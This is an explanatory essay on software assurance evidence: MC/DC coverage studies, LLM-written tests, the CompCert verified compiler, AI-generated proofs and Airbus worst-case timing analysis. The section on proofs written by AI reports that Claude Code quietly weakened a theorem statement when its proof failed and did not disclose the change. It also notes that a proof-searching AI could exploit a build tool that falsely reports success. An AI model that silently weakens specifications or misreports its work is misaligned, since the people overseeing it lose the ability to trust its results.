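TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, which shows that A independently affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. Four of the eight possible combinations are therefore enough. The difference grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions joined by "and" need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

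These four tests catch many programming mistakes. If the programmer types "or" instead of "and", the code becomes "(A or B) or C", and the test FTF gives true where the tester expects false. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that MC/DC tests usually catch a single wrong operator or variable.

These four tests can miss misplaced parentheses. If the code reads "A and (B or C)", all four still give the expected results. They also satisfy MC/DC for the wrong code, so the coverage report shows 100%. The wrong expression differs from the correct one only when A is false and C is true, and none of the four tests covers that case. Replacing TFT with FTT gives another set that satisfies MC/DC for the correct expression and catches the mistake. Whether a tester who satisfies MC/DC finds this error therefore depends on which set they choose.

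Coverage is even less likely to reveal a missing condition. Suppose the requirement is to shut down if "(A and B) or C" holds, except when a fourth condition, D, is true, and the programmer forgot D. If D is false in all four tests, they pass with full coverage. The code contains no D, so a coverage tool cannot report it as untested. Only a tester who has read the requirement will set D to true and see the program shut down when it should not.

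### Why tests must come from the requirements

Coverage combines behavioural and structural evidence by comparing a sample of the program's behaviour with the program's structure. It does not give a failure rate, but unlike a list of passed tests, it can reveal code that the tests never reached.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen quote an official clarification of DO-178B that gives the reasoning. Testers first write tests from the requirements. If these tests exercise every required function and some code has still not run, somebody has to explain that code. Under DO-178B, the explanation may be that the tests are incomplete or that the requirements omit something the program needs to do. The code may also be dead, meaning that no input can reach it, or deactivated, meaning that the developers do not intend it to run in this configuration. Coverage therefore helps with the innocuity check described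 earlier, the search for anything else in the machine that could do harm.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes an avionics program in which one file reached only 62% statement coverage and 39% decision coverage. The analysis traced the missing coverage to support functions that the modelling tool Simulink had generated automatically and that the tests never called.

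The reasoning fails if the tester derives tests from the code. A tester who sees an unexecuted branch can write a test that runs it and copy the expected result from the program's actual behavior. Coverage then reaches 100% without anyone checking whether the branch should exist.

The measure also requires testable code with decisions to count. Later sections describe functions in Toyota's throttle software that a reviewer judged untestable, and neuron coverage, an attempt to apply the same idea to neural networks.

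### The satellite and the first round of tests

MIT built HETE-2, the High Energy Transient Explorer, for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely energetic flashes in the sky. The project had lost its first satellite to a rocket failure in 1996. HETE-2's attitude control software keeps the satellite pointing the right way. It reads sun sensors and magnetometers, which measure the magnetic field, and drives three magnetic coils and a spinning wheel. A software failure could lose the satellite or ruin the mission.

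The program had about 6,000 lines of C and ten modes. Modes 0 to 6 took the satellite from tumbling after release to a steady position facing the sun, with its solar paddles unfolded. The software then alternated between modes 7 and 8 for the day and night parts of each orbit, and mode 9 was a backup for commands from the ground. Dupuy and Leveson considered the software similar enough to avionics to test DO-178B's procedure on it.

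The testers began with tests based on the specification. A simulator supplied the direction of the sun, the magnetic field and the motion of the spacecraft. For each mode, they checked that the software entered and left it at the right time, that the software's stored values matched the state of the simulated satellite, and that the mode performed its function.

This round found many errors. The programmer had entered one threshold as 1.7453 radians per second instead of 0.0017453, a thousand times too high. In mode 3, the software skipped a required waiting time if one measurement triggered the change of mode. A bad initialisation could make the recorded time in a mode negative, and the software could then move to the next mode too early.

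### What the coverage analysis added

Dupuy and Leveson then used coverage tools to see what the tests had missed. Most of the gaps were in error-handling code. The simulations had not included a failed magnetometer, a communication error from a sensor, an absurd voltage reading or a clock that jumped backwards, so the code for these events had never run. They also found a function for limiting the coils' magnetic moment that nothing called. It was unnecessary because another part of the software already applied the limit.

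One gap came from a change that the developers had made in only part of the code. The controller needs an inertia matrix, which describes how the satellite resists being turned, and the correct matrix depends on whether the solar paddles are folded or deployed. The code chose between two matrices by checking whether a flag called "paddles deployed" equaled 1. Originally the flag could only be 0 or 1, but the developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit to track them separately, so the value with all four deployed became 15. Several places in the code still checked for 1, so the controller used the matrix for folded paddles when the paddles were fully deployed.

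The two matrices were so similar that nobody noticed the mistake in the simulations. The coverage analysis revealed it because the condition "equal to 1" had never been true.

An error involving the same flag blocked a branch that was supposed to take the software from mode 2 to mode 8 when the cameras were tracking and the paddles were deployed. The specification did not contain this branch, so no test based on the specification had tried it. The code also checked for communication errors, clock jumps and bad voltage readings, and these checks were missing from the specification too.

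Dupuy and Leveson wrote additional tests to fill the gaps in coverage. Most of the newly tested code worked. But the program crashed when one test selected an incorrect magnetometer value, because the error-handling code had never set a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) that the program used later. In another test, a communication error on one sun sensor caused the software to discard the data from all of them, which made sense for a short interruption but not if one sensor failed permanently.

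### How much the study supports MC/DC

These findings are good evidence for measuring coverage, but weaker evidence for choosing MC/DC over a simpler measure. The line that selected the matrix for deployed paddles had never run, so even statement coverage would have exposed it. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that decision coverage could have found the paddle problem, but say that this depended on a small detail of the expression. They report one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have caused no damage. Their conclusion that a lower level of coverage would "clearly" not have been enough is therefore weakly supported.

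The program's style also limited what MC/DC could add. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and for the other 89% MC/DC and decision coverage are the same. This is why Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC hardly more difficult to achieve than decision coverage. The decisions were simple because the programmers had replaced compound conditions with nested "if" statements, which are easy to get wrong. Confusion in this kind of logic caused the missing waiting time in mode 3.

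Measuring coverage and designing the additional tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The share could well be higher for other software. Here, the specification of the mode changes closely resembled the structure of the code, so the first round of tests had already covered much of the code.

Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that results from one program are not conclusive. They also ran the tests on a Sun workstation, whereas the satellite used a different processor that required a different compiler. Any errors introduced by that compiler would not have appeared in the study. DO-178B requires this kind of testing to be done in the target environment.

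The study also did not compare MC/DC with other ways of choosing extra tests for the same effort. It compared specification-based tests with the same tests plus those added for MC/DC. More tests will usually find more errors, so the result does not show whether MC/DC is a good way to choose them.

### Tests generated only to reach coverage

Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, made that comparison with computer-generated tests. They used four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. For each system they made up to 250 faulty copies, each with one small change such as a wrong operator. They used a tool called a model checker to search for inputs that would satisfy MC/DC. They compared these tests with random ones of the same total length,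 checking only the system's outputs.

| System | Faults found by MC/DC tests | Faults found by random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, drug delivery | 31.6% | 11.3% |
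| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests did better on all four avionics systems. The generated tests tended to be short and to change only a few inputs, leaving the others at false or zero. These tests made a condition affect its own decision, but the effect often did not reach an output. If a program stores the result of "(A and B) or C" in x and then computes "x and D", changing A, B or C has no effect on the final result while D is false. When the researchers also checked the internal variables, the MC/DC tests found 88.6% of the faults in the first cockpit display system instead of 18.6%. Checking every internal variable is usually too much work in practice, because somebody must specify the correct value of each one.

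The other three systems gave the opposite result. Large parts of their behaviour appear only after a particular sequence of events, which random inputs seldom produce. On the docking model, random tests met fewer than half of the MC/DC requirements. Even there, the generated tests missed most of the faults.

The infusion pump also came with ten real faults from an earlier version. On the drug delivery part, 27.3% of the random tests exposed a failure, but only 1.8% of the MC/DC tests did. These are shares of tests, not of faults, because the researchers could not tell which fault had caused which failure. Many of the real faults were omissions. For example, the developers had not handled the case where requests to start and cancel an infusion arrived together. As with the missing condition D, there was no code for the coverage tool to examine.

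### The same function, written differently

MC/DC also depends on how the programmer writes an expression. Consider again "(A and B) or C", but now suppose that the programmer computes it in two lines:

x = A and B
output = x or C

The tests TTF, TFT, FTT and FFF satisfy MC/DC for each line taken separately. They do not satisfy it for the one-line version, which requires two tests missing from the set, FTF and TFF. This matters if the "and" is a mistake and the requirement was "A or B or C". All four tests would still give the expected results, because in them C is true whenever A and B differ. Either of the missing tests would expose the mistake.

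The example is adapted from *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, in which Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008) measured the effect on six avionics systems. They generated tests that achieved the maximum possible MC/DC on a version with many small steps, then ran the same tests on a version with the same function but longer expressions. On average, the tests achieved 29.5% less of the possible coverage. In the worst case, part of a cockpit display system, coverage fell from 100% to 13.6%. Full coverage of the rewritten version of that system took 463 tests, compared with 23 for the original. Two toy examples showed almost no change, probably because their decisions were simple.

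Rajan and colleagues measured coverage, not the number of faults found, but their result matters for anyone reviewing a coverage claim. Two reviewers who run the same tests on the same code with the same tool should get the same figure. However, its meaning depends on the style of the code, and a developer can raise the figure by changing that style, without adding tests. A reviewer who sees "100% MC/DC" would therefore need to look at the code as well.

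### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of MC/DC can answer that John Chilenski and Steven Miller, who set out the method in 1994, recommended it as a check on tests written for other reasons and never intended it as a target. Gay and colleagues' results give some support to using it as a check. On the avionics systems, test suites selected from a random pool to match the pool's MC/DC coverage usually found slightly more faults than purely random suites of the same size. For vertical flight guidance, the selected suites found 81.9% of the faults, compared with 76.6% for the random ones. In the HETE-2 study, too, the tests came first and coverage was used to check them.

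The final coverage figure does not show the order in which the work was done. Gay and colleagues think some developers will inevitably use automatic test generators to save money. A reviewer can guard against this by tracing each test to a requirement and asking where its expected result came from.

A more technical reply is to change the measure. Observable MC/DC, which several of the same researchers developed, requires the effect of each condition to reach a variable that the test checks, usually an output. In the example with D, a test would count towards coverage of A, B or C only if D was true. Splitting an expression into several lines then gives much less advantage, because the effect must pass through all of them.

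On the four avionics systems, tests generated for observable MC/DC found between 90.5% and 97.5% of the seeded faults, while random tests of equal size found between 77.4% and 90.1%. This is a large improvement on ordinary MC/DC, but such tests are harder to generate and take more resources, and they still cannot cover code that is missing from the program. On the real faults in the pump's alarm system, 40.4% of the observable MC/DC tests failed, and so exposed a fault, compared with 94.4% of the random tests. Much of that difference came from one fault that random inputs triggered almost every time, which made the system miss any alarm condition present at the first step.

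### Tests written by AI

AI models can now write both a program and its tests, which makes high coverage easy to achieve. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs…* (2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues had five language models write solutions to short programming tasks. They collected 6,066 faulty programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose, and for each program selected AI-written tests until the selection matched the coverage of the whole pool. Tests selected for statement coverage made 32.9% of the faulty programs produce a wrong result, and tests selected for branch coverage (much the same as decision coverage) 38.9%. Yet the tests detected only about 1–2% of the faults, because the expected results written into them were usually wrong as well.

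*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of this. A Java method was supposed to return true if two pieces of text contained the same characters, even if the program stored them in different formats, but a faulty version returned false when the formats differed. A language model wrote a test that expected "false" when it was given the faulty method and "true" when it was given the repaired one.

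Zhao and colleagues examined 101,123 tests written by 11 AI models. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. When the code already contained the bug, coverage was a poor predictor of whether the tests would find it. High coverage is therefore some evidence that AI-written tests will catch mistakes later introduced into a working program, but a safety assessor usually has to answer the harder question of whether the program is already correct.

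In Hamidi and colleagues' experiment, hiding the code from the model and supplying just the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average. Most of their models were small and inexpensive, so better models may do better. But whatever the model's ability, a test that takes its expected result from the code will pass even when the code is wrong.

What a test writer knows about the bugs can matter much more than coverage. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written tests detected 20 of 29 real bugs and existing human tests detected only 5, although average line coverage across the whole study was similar, at 88.5% for the AI tests and 84.8% for the human tests. The model had seen the correction for each bug and the people who wrote the human tests had not, so the comparison is weak evidence of who writes better tests. It does show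 that tests with similar coverage can differ greatly in how many bugs they detect.

Some researchers have instead asked models to write tests from requirements, as aviation practice requires. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment by Korraprolu and colleagues with six general-purpose models and 25 written requirements. The tests averaged 78.9% decision coverage but only 43.9% MC/DC. One of the models was ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

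### What aviation rules require now

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept MC/DC as the requirement for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Level B needs decision coverage, level C needs statement coverage, and level D has no structural coverage requirement. The target is 100%, according to the tool maker LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), and developers must find out why any remaining code did not run. If the tests were incomplete, developers add more based on the requirements (Mobility Engineering Tech, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*). The standard does not require observable MC/DC.

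The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which remains in force, describes DO-178C as one acceptable way, but not the only way, to satisfy the regulations. A company that chooses it must meet every objective for the software's level. Level A has 71 objectives, according to the tool maker Rapita Systems, and only a few of them concern coverage. Companies with established DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software, provided the processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. European guidance is harmonised with the American document as far as practicable, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

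Developers normally measure coverage on the source code, but the compiler may add machine instructions that correspond to no line of it. Tests that achieve full MC/DC on the source can leave those instructions unexercised, so Level A also requires the developer to trace the machine code back to the source and separately verify whatever the compiler has added.

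## Proof compared with random testing: the CompCert compiler

A compiler translates the source code that people write and read into the instructions that a processor runs. Most of the evidence in the last two sections concerned source code, but the machine can still misbehave if the compiler mistranslates a correct program.

Compilers make such mistakes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a short function that compared 1 with 255. One version of the widely used GCC compiler, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, translated the function so that it treated 1 as the larger number.

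Tests of the compiled program can catch an error like this as well as the programmer's own mistakes, but proofs and reviews of the source code cannot. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler bug can invalidate everything they established. Makers of critical software often switch off the compiler's optimisations, which speed up the program, and review the machine code by hand. Leroy and his colleagues instead built CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and proved that it translates correctly.

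### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something the language leaves undefined. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one, and write C ⇓ B if running C can produce behaviour B. If S never goes wrong and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, then

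for every behaviour B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

The compiled program therefore does only what the source program allows. Where C allows more than one option, such as different orders for evaluating parts of an expression, the compiler may choose among them. If analysts have proved that a source program signals a trip whenever two readings exceed the limit, the theorem implies that the compiled program does too, so they need not repeat the analysis on machine code. The theorem does not cover how long the program takes, because its definition of behaviour excludes time.

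Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only ordinary testing can show that CompCert is useful. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a source program with undefined behaviour. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, describe a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program may finish normally, or it may overwrite the address the processor should return to and continue running from an unpredictable location. Users need separate evidence that their source code contains no such errors, and the next section describes tools that provide it.

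### A proof that others can recheck

The 2009 version of CompCert translated a program in 14 passes. For each pass, the developers proved that every step of the program before the pass corresponds to steps of the program after it, with the same inputs and outputs. They then chained these results to prove the theorem for the whole translation.

Some compiler passes were too hard to prove correct directly. One of them assigns variables to registers, the processor's few fast storage places. Two variables cannot share a register while the program still needs both values. If a program needs a and b at the same time, then b and c, but never a and c, then a and c can share register 1 while b goes in register 2. Finding a good assignment for hundreds of variables is difficult, but checking one is easy. The developers therefore left the search unproved and proved only a simple checker, which stops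 the compilation if it finds a conflict. Because of this check, a bug in the search can prevent a program from compiling but cannot make CompCert compile it incorrectly.

The developers wrote the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant. A person guides Coq through the argument, and Coq builds a complete formal proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof against the rules of logic. Anyone with the files can rerun this check without having to trust Leroy or his colleagues.

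A machine-checked proof also reduces what a second reviewer has to read. The whole CompCert development had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Roughly 32,000 of those lines were the correctness proof, which the proof checker's kernel can check for the reviewer. The reviewer still has to judge the statement of the theorem and the roughly 4,200 lines that define the meaning of the languages involved. Of the arguments covered so far, this is the easiest for another reviewer to check. At Darlington, Richard Taylor had to redo many of the proofs by hand.

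Leroy lists what a reviewer still has to trust:

- the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions
- the unproved stages at either end, which read the source text and produce the final executable file
- the tools that turned CompCert itself into a working program
- Coq.

He worries least about Coq. The definitions are the most delicate part, because Coq's kernel would also accept a proof about the wrong version of C. Similarly, the Darlington tables could match the code and still be wrong about the reactor.

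### Six years of computing time

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program does a long series of calculations and prints a single number summarising the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually one whose number was in the minority.

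The vote replaces the oracle that a tester normally needs, but only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose freely, and much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. The vote would also fail if most of the compilers shared a mistake. This is a reasonable worry, because separately written programs failed on the same inputs in the earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs occur in passes that work on an internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

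In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Most of the reports concerned two open-source compilers.

| Compiler | Front end (reads the source) | Middle end (optimises) | Back end (writes machine code) | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 | 79 |
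| LLVM | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 | 202 |

GCC's developers marked 25 of its bugs as serious enough to block a release. Yet adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage of the compiler only from 75.13% to 75.58%. With optimisation turned off, 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs still appeared.

CompCert mistranslated some programs. In one, the source compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large number, so the comparison gave the wrong answer. This bug and five others were in front-end code that the proof did not cover. Two more came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no limit on the number in a 16-bit instruction field, and CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432, which does not fit. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the number,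 as the developers had assumed it would. The researchers also found a few crashes, which the theorem permits.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, although it found them there in every other compiler tested. Leroy responded to the reports of bugs elsewhere in CompCert by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, despite about six years of processor time.

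### How much the comparison supports proof

This is an unusually direct test of structural evidence. The proof implied that certain parts of CompCert would contain no mistranslations, and random testing found none there in a very large sample of behaviour. The bugs it did find were in unproved code and in a model that left out a fact about the processor.

Without the proof, the clean test record would have been weaker evidence. In a separate run of one million random programs, LLVM 2.8 mistranslated about two (0.0002%). By the rule of three, a compiler with no failures in a million programs could still have a failure rate of three in a million. That run could not have distinguished a perfect compiler from LLVM 2.8, whose developers had by then fixed many of the bugs Csmith found. Csmith also generated no floating-point arithmetic, which flight control software uses, and no recursion or dynamic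 memory, so the case for CompCert on these features rests on the proof.

CompCert probably had fewer bugs than GCC partly because it performs fewer optimisations. Simplicity alone is not enough, though, since Yang and colleagues found that TCC, a small compiler that barely optimises, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in another kind of software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They studied three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data, each with a machine-checked proof. The hard part of such a system is the protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent when messages go missing or a computer fails. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Four mature systems without proofs had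 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, but the researchers warn against comparing the counts because those systems were much larger and had far more users.

Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the layer connecting the proved code to the network and the disk. For example, one server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces. Two other bugs were in specifications, and three were in the tools that ran the proofs. If the proving program crashed, one of these tools, the build tool, did not detect the error message and reported success, so any program would pass.

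One specification did not require a server to execute each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable duplicate protection, and the program still passed. The system's developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they had never meant the specification to guarantee single execution. An application that relied on single execution, such as one counting payments, could still go wrong.

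Failures can also occur in proved code. In another case, a server ran out of memory for nested function calls when a computer that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up. The function responsible came from proved code, but the proof did not account for memory. A reviewer therefore has to ask which properties the proof covers, as well as which parts of the program.

### Aircraft and emergency generators

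Airbus's method of verifying compiled flight control code works only with compiler optimisation off, which gave it a practical reason to be interested in CompCert. The programs consist largely of C code that a generator assembles from a library of standard blocks. Without optimisation, the compiler always turns a given block into one of a few known patterns of machine instructions, so engineers can verify the patterns once instead of checking every program. An optimising compiler merges neighbouring blocks and destroys the patterns.

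In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues used CompCert to compile about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program. Compared with Airbus's unoptimised code, the computed limit on running time fell by an average of 10.6% per task, and the code was 13.8% smaller. Leroy had found CompCert's output 7% to 12% slower than optimised GCC code. The benefit to Airbus was that CompCert's proof might make optimisation acceptable at all.

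To track the blocks, the team marked the start and end of each one with the values of its variables. CompCert's theorem treats each mark as if the program had printed it, so the compiled program must reach the marks in the same order and with the same values. The marks add no instructions to the compiled program. The team left open how certifiers would interpret DO-178 for a proved compiler.

The engine maker MTU used CompCert in the controller for diesel generators that supply a nuclear plant if the electrical grid fails. Kästner and colleagues, who include employees of MTU and of AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, report that the computed processor load fell by about 28%, again compared with unoptimised code. MTU relied on the proof only for the main translation. It used a test suite for the stage that prepares the source text, and a separate tool to compare the final executable with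 CompCert's output. These checks cover the stages before and after the main translation, where Yang and colleagues had found bugs, though some of the evidence is behavioural.

AbsInt announced that CompCert qualified in early 2026 for use on a computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners (*Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, Aerospace Innovations, 2026). AbsInt says this was the first time developers of critical avionics could claim certification credit under DO-178C for their choice of compiler. In practice, proofs about the source code can replace some tests of the compiled code.

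CompCert covers only part of the path from design to machine code. Nuclear engineers usually specify control systems as diagrams. Kreckel and Bérard (2026) write in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that the industry's standards and regulators emphasise preserving the meaning all the way from the diagram to the machine code.

### Proofs written by AI

Such proofs are uncommon because they take so much labour. By 2018 CompCert's proof had grown to 100,000 lines and taken six person-years, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes formal verification as still rare in production systems. AI models are now removing much of this labour.

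*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how the AI system Claude Code proved correct one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Coq's own programming language. The pass names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x), then f(y)". The AI wrote about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours. At the CompCert project's rate, that many lines would have taken about half a person-year, although the AI's proof was probably wordier than a human one. Experts had needed several months for a related pass, but they also had to invent the technique, and the AI could use their finished proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou guided the work, corrected two steps by hand and did not record the hours spent supervising.

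Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the human guidance in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. Their agent, Aria, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. It also proved all 217 lemmas about four components of the Rust programming language's standard library. Paraskevopoulou cites a 2025 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which a model proved 38% of the theorems sampled from a verified file system. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas were already public, so Claude may have seen some of them in training. Aria was also given the statements of the lemmas, which somebody would have to write in a new project.

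The kernel checks an AI's proof exactly as it checks a person's, so the author's reliability does not matter as long as the theorem is the right one. In Paraskevopoulou's project, the theorem was briefly the wrong one. The AI was supposed to prove that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. When the standard method failed, the AI removed a bound from the statement and did not report the change. The new statement was easy to prove and nearly worthless. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the missing bound. The finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

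When proofs take little effort to produce, the reviewer's work therefore shifts towards the specification and the tools. Fonseca and colleagues observed that bugs in proof tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary. The same applies to an AI that tries thousands of proofs until the tool accepts one, since it may come across a fault like the one in the build tool without intending to deceive. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and runs the proof again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may omit something important, and a person can look at what the tool disabled.

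## Bounds on worst-case behaviour: Airbus flight computers and Ariane 5

CompCert's theorem does not cover how long a program takes to run, but a correct answer that arrives too late can be as dangerous in a flight computer as a wrong one. In one Airbus program, a clock starts 24 tasks in a fixed order and repeats the cycle for as long as the aircraft has power. Nothing can interrupt a task, so each must finish before the clock starts the next. Every task's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take on that hardware, must therefore be shorter than the clock period.

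Engineers cannot find the exact WCET of a real program, because the program has far too many possible runs. They can instead calculate an upper bound. The bound is sound if no run can exceed it, and tight if it is not far above the true WCET. For a task that takes a few milliseconds, a bound of ten seconds would be sound but too loose to be useful.

### Why the longest measured run is not enough

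Suppose a task needs 40 processor cycles to start up and then repeats a loop at most 16 times. A pass through the loop takes 12 cycles if a sensor reading is normal and 20 if the program has to correct it. The longest possible run has 16 slow passes and takes 40 + 16 × 20 = 360 cycles.

Somebody who only times the task will probably never see that run. If the loop always makes 16 passes and each has an independent, even chance of being slow, all 16 are slow in one run out of 65,536. The longest of 1,000 timed runs will most likely contain 14 slow passes and take 344 cycles. The chance that any of them takes the full 360 is about 1.5%. The tester could add a margin to 344, but the measurements do not show how large it should be. In service, a broken sensor could make every reading need correction, and every run would then take 360 cycles.

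Airbus used to avoid this problem by timing small pieces of the program, as Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues explain in *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program* (2005). The 24-task program consisted almost entirely of copies of small standard blocks, such as logic gates, additions and digital filters. Each block had few possible paths, so engineers could measure its longest time under the worst starting conditions. Since each copy ran exactly once, they more or less added up the times.

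This worked as long as an instruction always took the same time. It stopped working when Airbus adopted the PowerPC MPC755, a faster processor on which an instruction's time depends on what ran before it. One reason is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading data that is in the cache (a hit) is quick, but fetching it from main memory when it is not (a miss) takes much longer. The processor also works on several instructions at once in a pipeline, so each instruction's time depends on the instructions around it. Memory refreshes and input/output devices also delay the program at moments it does not control.

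Suppose each pass of the loop also reads the same table entry, and a cache miss adds 30 cycles. If the entry stays in the cache after the first pass, only that pass can miss, and the bound is 390 cycles. If other data might push the entry out between passes, every pass may miss, and the bound rises to 40 + 16 × (20 + 30) = 840 cycles.

Timing the pieces separately leads to a figure like the 840. Engineers would have to assume that every block starts with the cache in its worst state, even if the previous block has just loaded the data it needs. They also could no longer be sure which state was the worst, or that adding the separate times was safe. When Airbus compared the two methods on the 24-task program, the older method overestimated so much that its figures were useless.

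### Calculating a bound step by step

Airbus replaced the measurements with aiT, a tool from CompCert's vendor, AbsInt. It reads the executable file and calculates a bound without running the program. Because it works on the machine code, a compiler mistake cannot make the bound apply to the wrong instructions. The calculation has six steps:

1. **Control flow.** The tool decodes the instructions and rebuilds a map of which can follow which. In the example, the map contains the start-up code and a loop with two branches.
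2. **Value ranges.** For each point in the program, it calculates a range that includes every value a register can hold there. This also shows which memory addresses the program may read and which branches it can never take.
3. **Loop bounds.** If the ranges show that a counter starts at 0, rises by one on each pass and stops the loop by 16, the loop makes at most 16 passes.
4. **Cache.** The tool works out which reads are certain to be hits.
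5. **Pipeline.** It calculates the longest time for each stretch of code without branches, here 40, 12 and 20 cycles, plus any cache misses.
6. **Longest path.** It finds the combination of stretches with the largest total.

The last step is a small optimisation problem. If f is the number of fast passes and s the number of slow ones, the tool maximises 40 + 12f + 20s subject to f + s ≤ 16. The maximum is 360, at s = 16, excluding cache misses. If somebody can show that the program corrects at most every second reading, the extra constraint s ≤ 8 reduces the bound to 296.

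The value, cache and pipeline steps use a mathematical method called abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with a simpler description that includes all of them. If x is between 0 and 10 and y is between 5 and 6, then x + y is between 5 and 16. The real program cannot produce a result above 16, though it may never produce 16 itself. Similarly, if the analysis cannot determine whether a table entry is still in the cache, it has to allow for a miss. Missing information therefore raises the bound but does not make it unsound.

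### Airbus's results

For the 24-task program, Souyris and colleagues report bounds that were typically about 25% above the longest measured times. If a task's longest measured time was 8 milliseconds, for instance, its bound would be about 10, and its true WCET would lie somewhere between the two. Part of the gap comes from the tool's conservative estimates and part from slower runs that the tests missed, but the figures do not show how much comes from each.

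A second program was harder to analyse. It reads a list of operations from a configuration table and carries them out one by one, so its timing depends heavily on the table. The bounds were about 50% above the measured times, partly because the engineers struggled to set up test conditions close to the worst case. The bounds were still low enough to show that the program would meet its deadlines, which the older method could not show.

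There were 256 such tables, for different tasks and different computers on the aircraft. Each took about 12 hours to analyse on average, so analysing them all on one machine would have taken about 128 days. Airbus spread the work over many machines. It wanted to be able to change a table quickly, and automatic calculation let it get a new bound for each table instead of assuming that an old one still applied.

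The bounds also depend on annotations, which are facts that people supplied by hand. For example, the program looked up sines and cosines in a table, using a floating-point number to find the position. The tool did not analyse floating-point arithmetic, so it could not tell which addresses the program might read, and an engineer had to specify the range. Other annotations gave the limits of some loops, the possible values of input data, and values left over from earlier runs. Many annotations applied to blocks that appear repeatedly in the program, so Airbus wrote another program to generate the repeated annotations.

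A wrong annotation can make the result wrong without any warning. If an engineer enters 16 for a loop that can run 20 times, the tool will report 360 cycles for a task that can take 440. A second reviewer who reruns the calculation will also get 360, so finding the mistake requires checking where the 16 came from. The reviewer can at least do this, because the annotations are in a file they can read.

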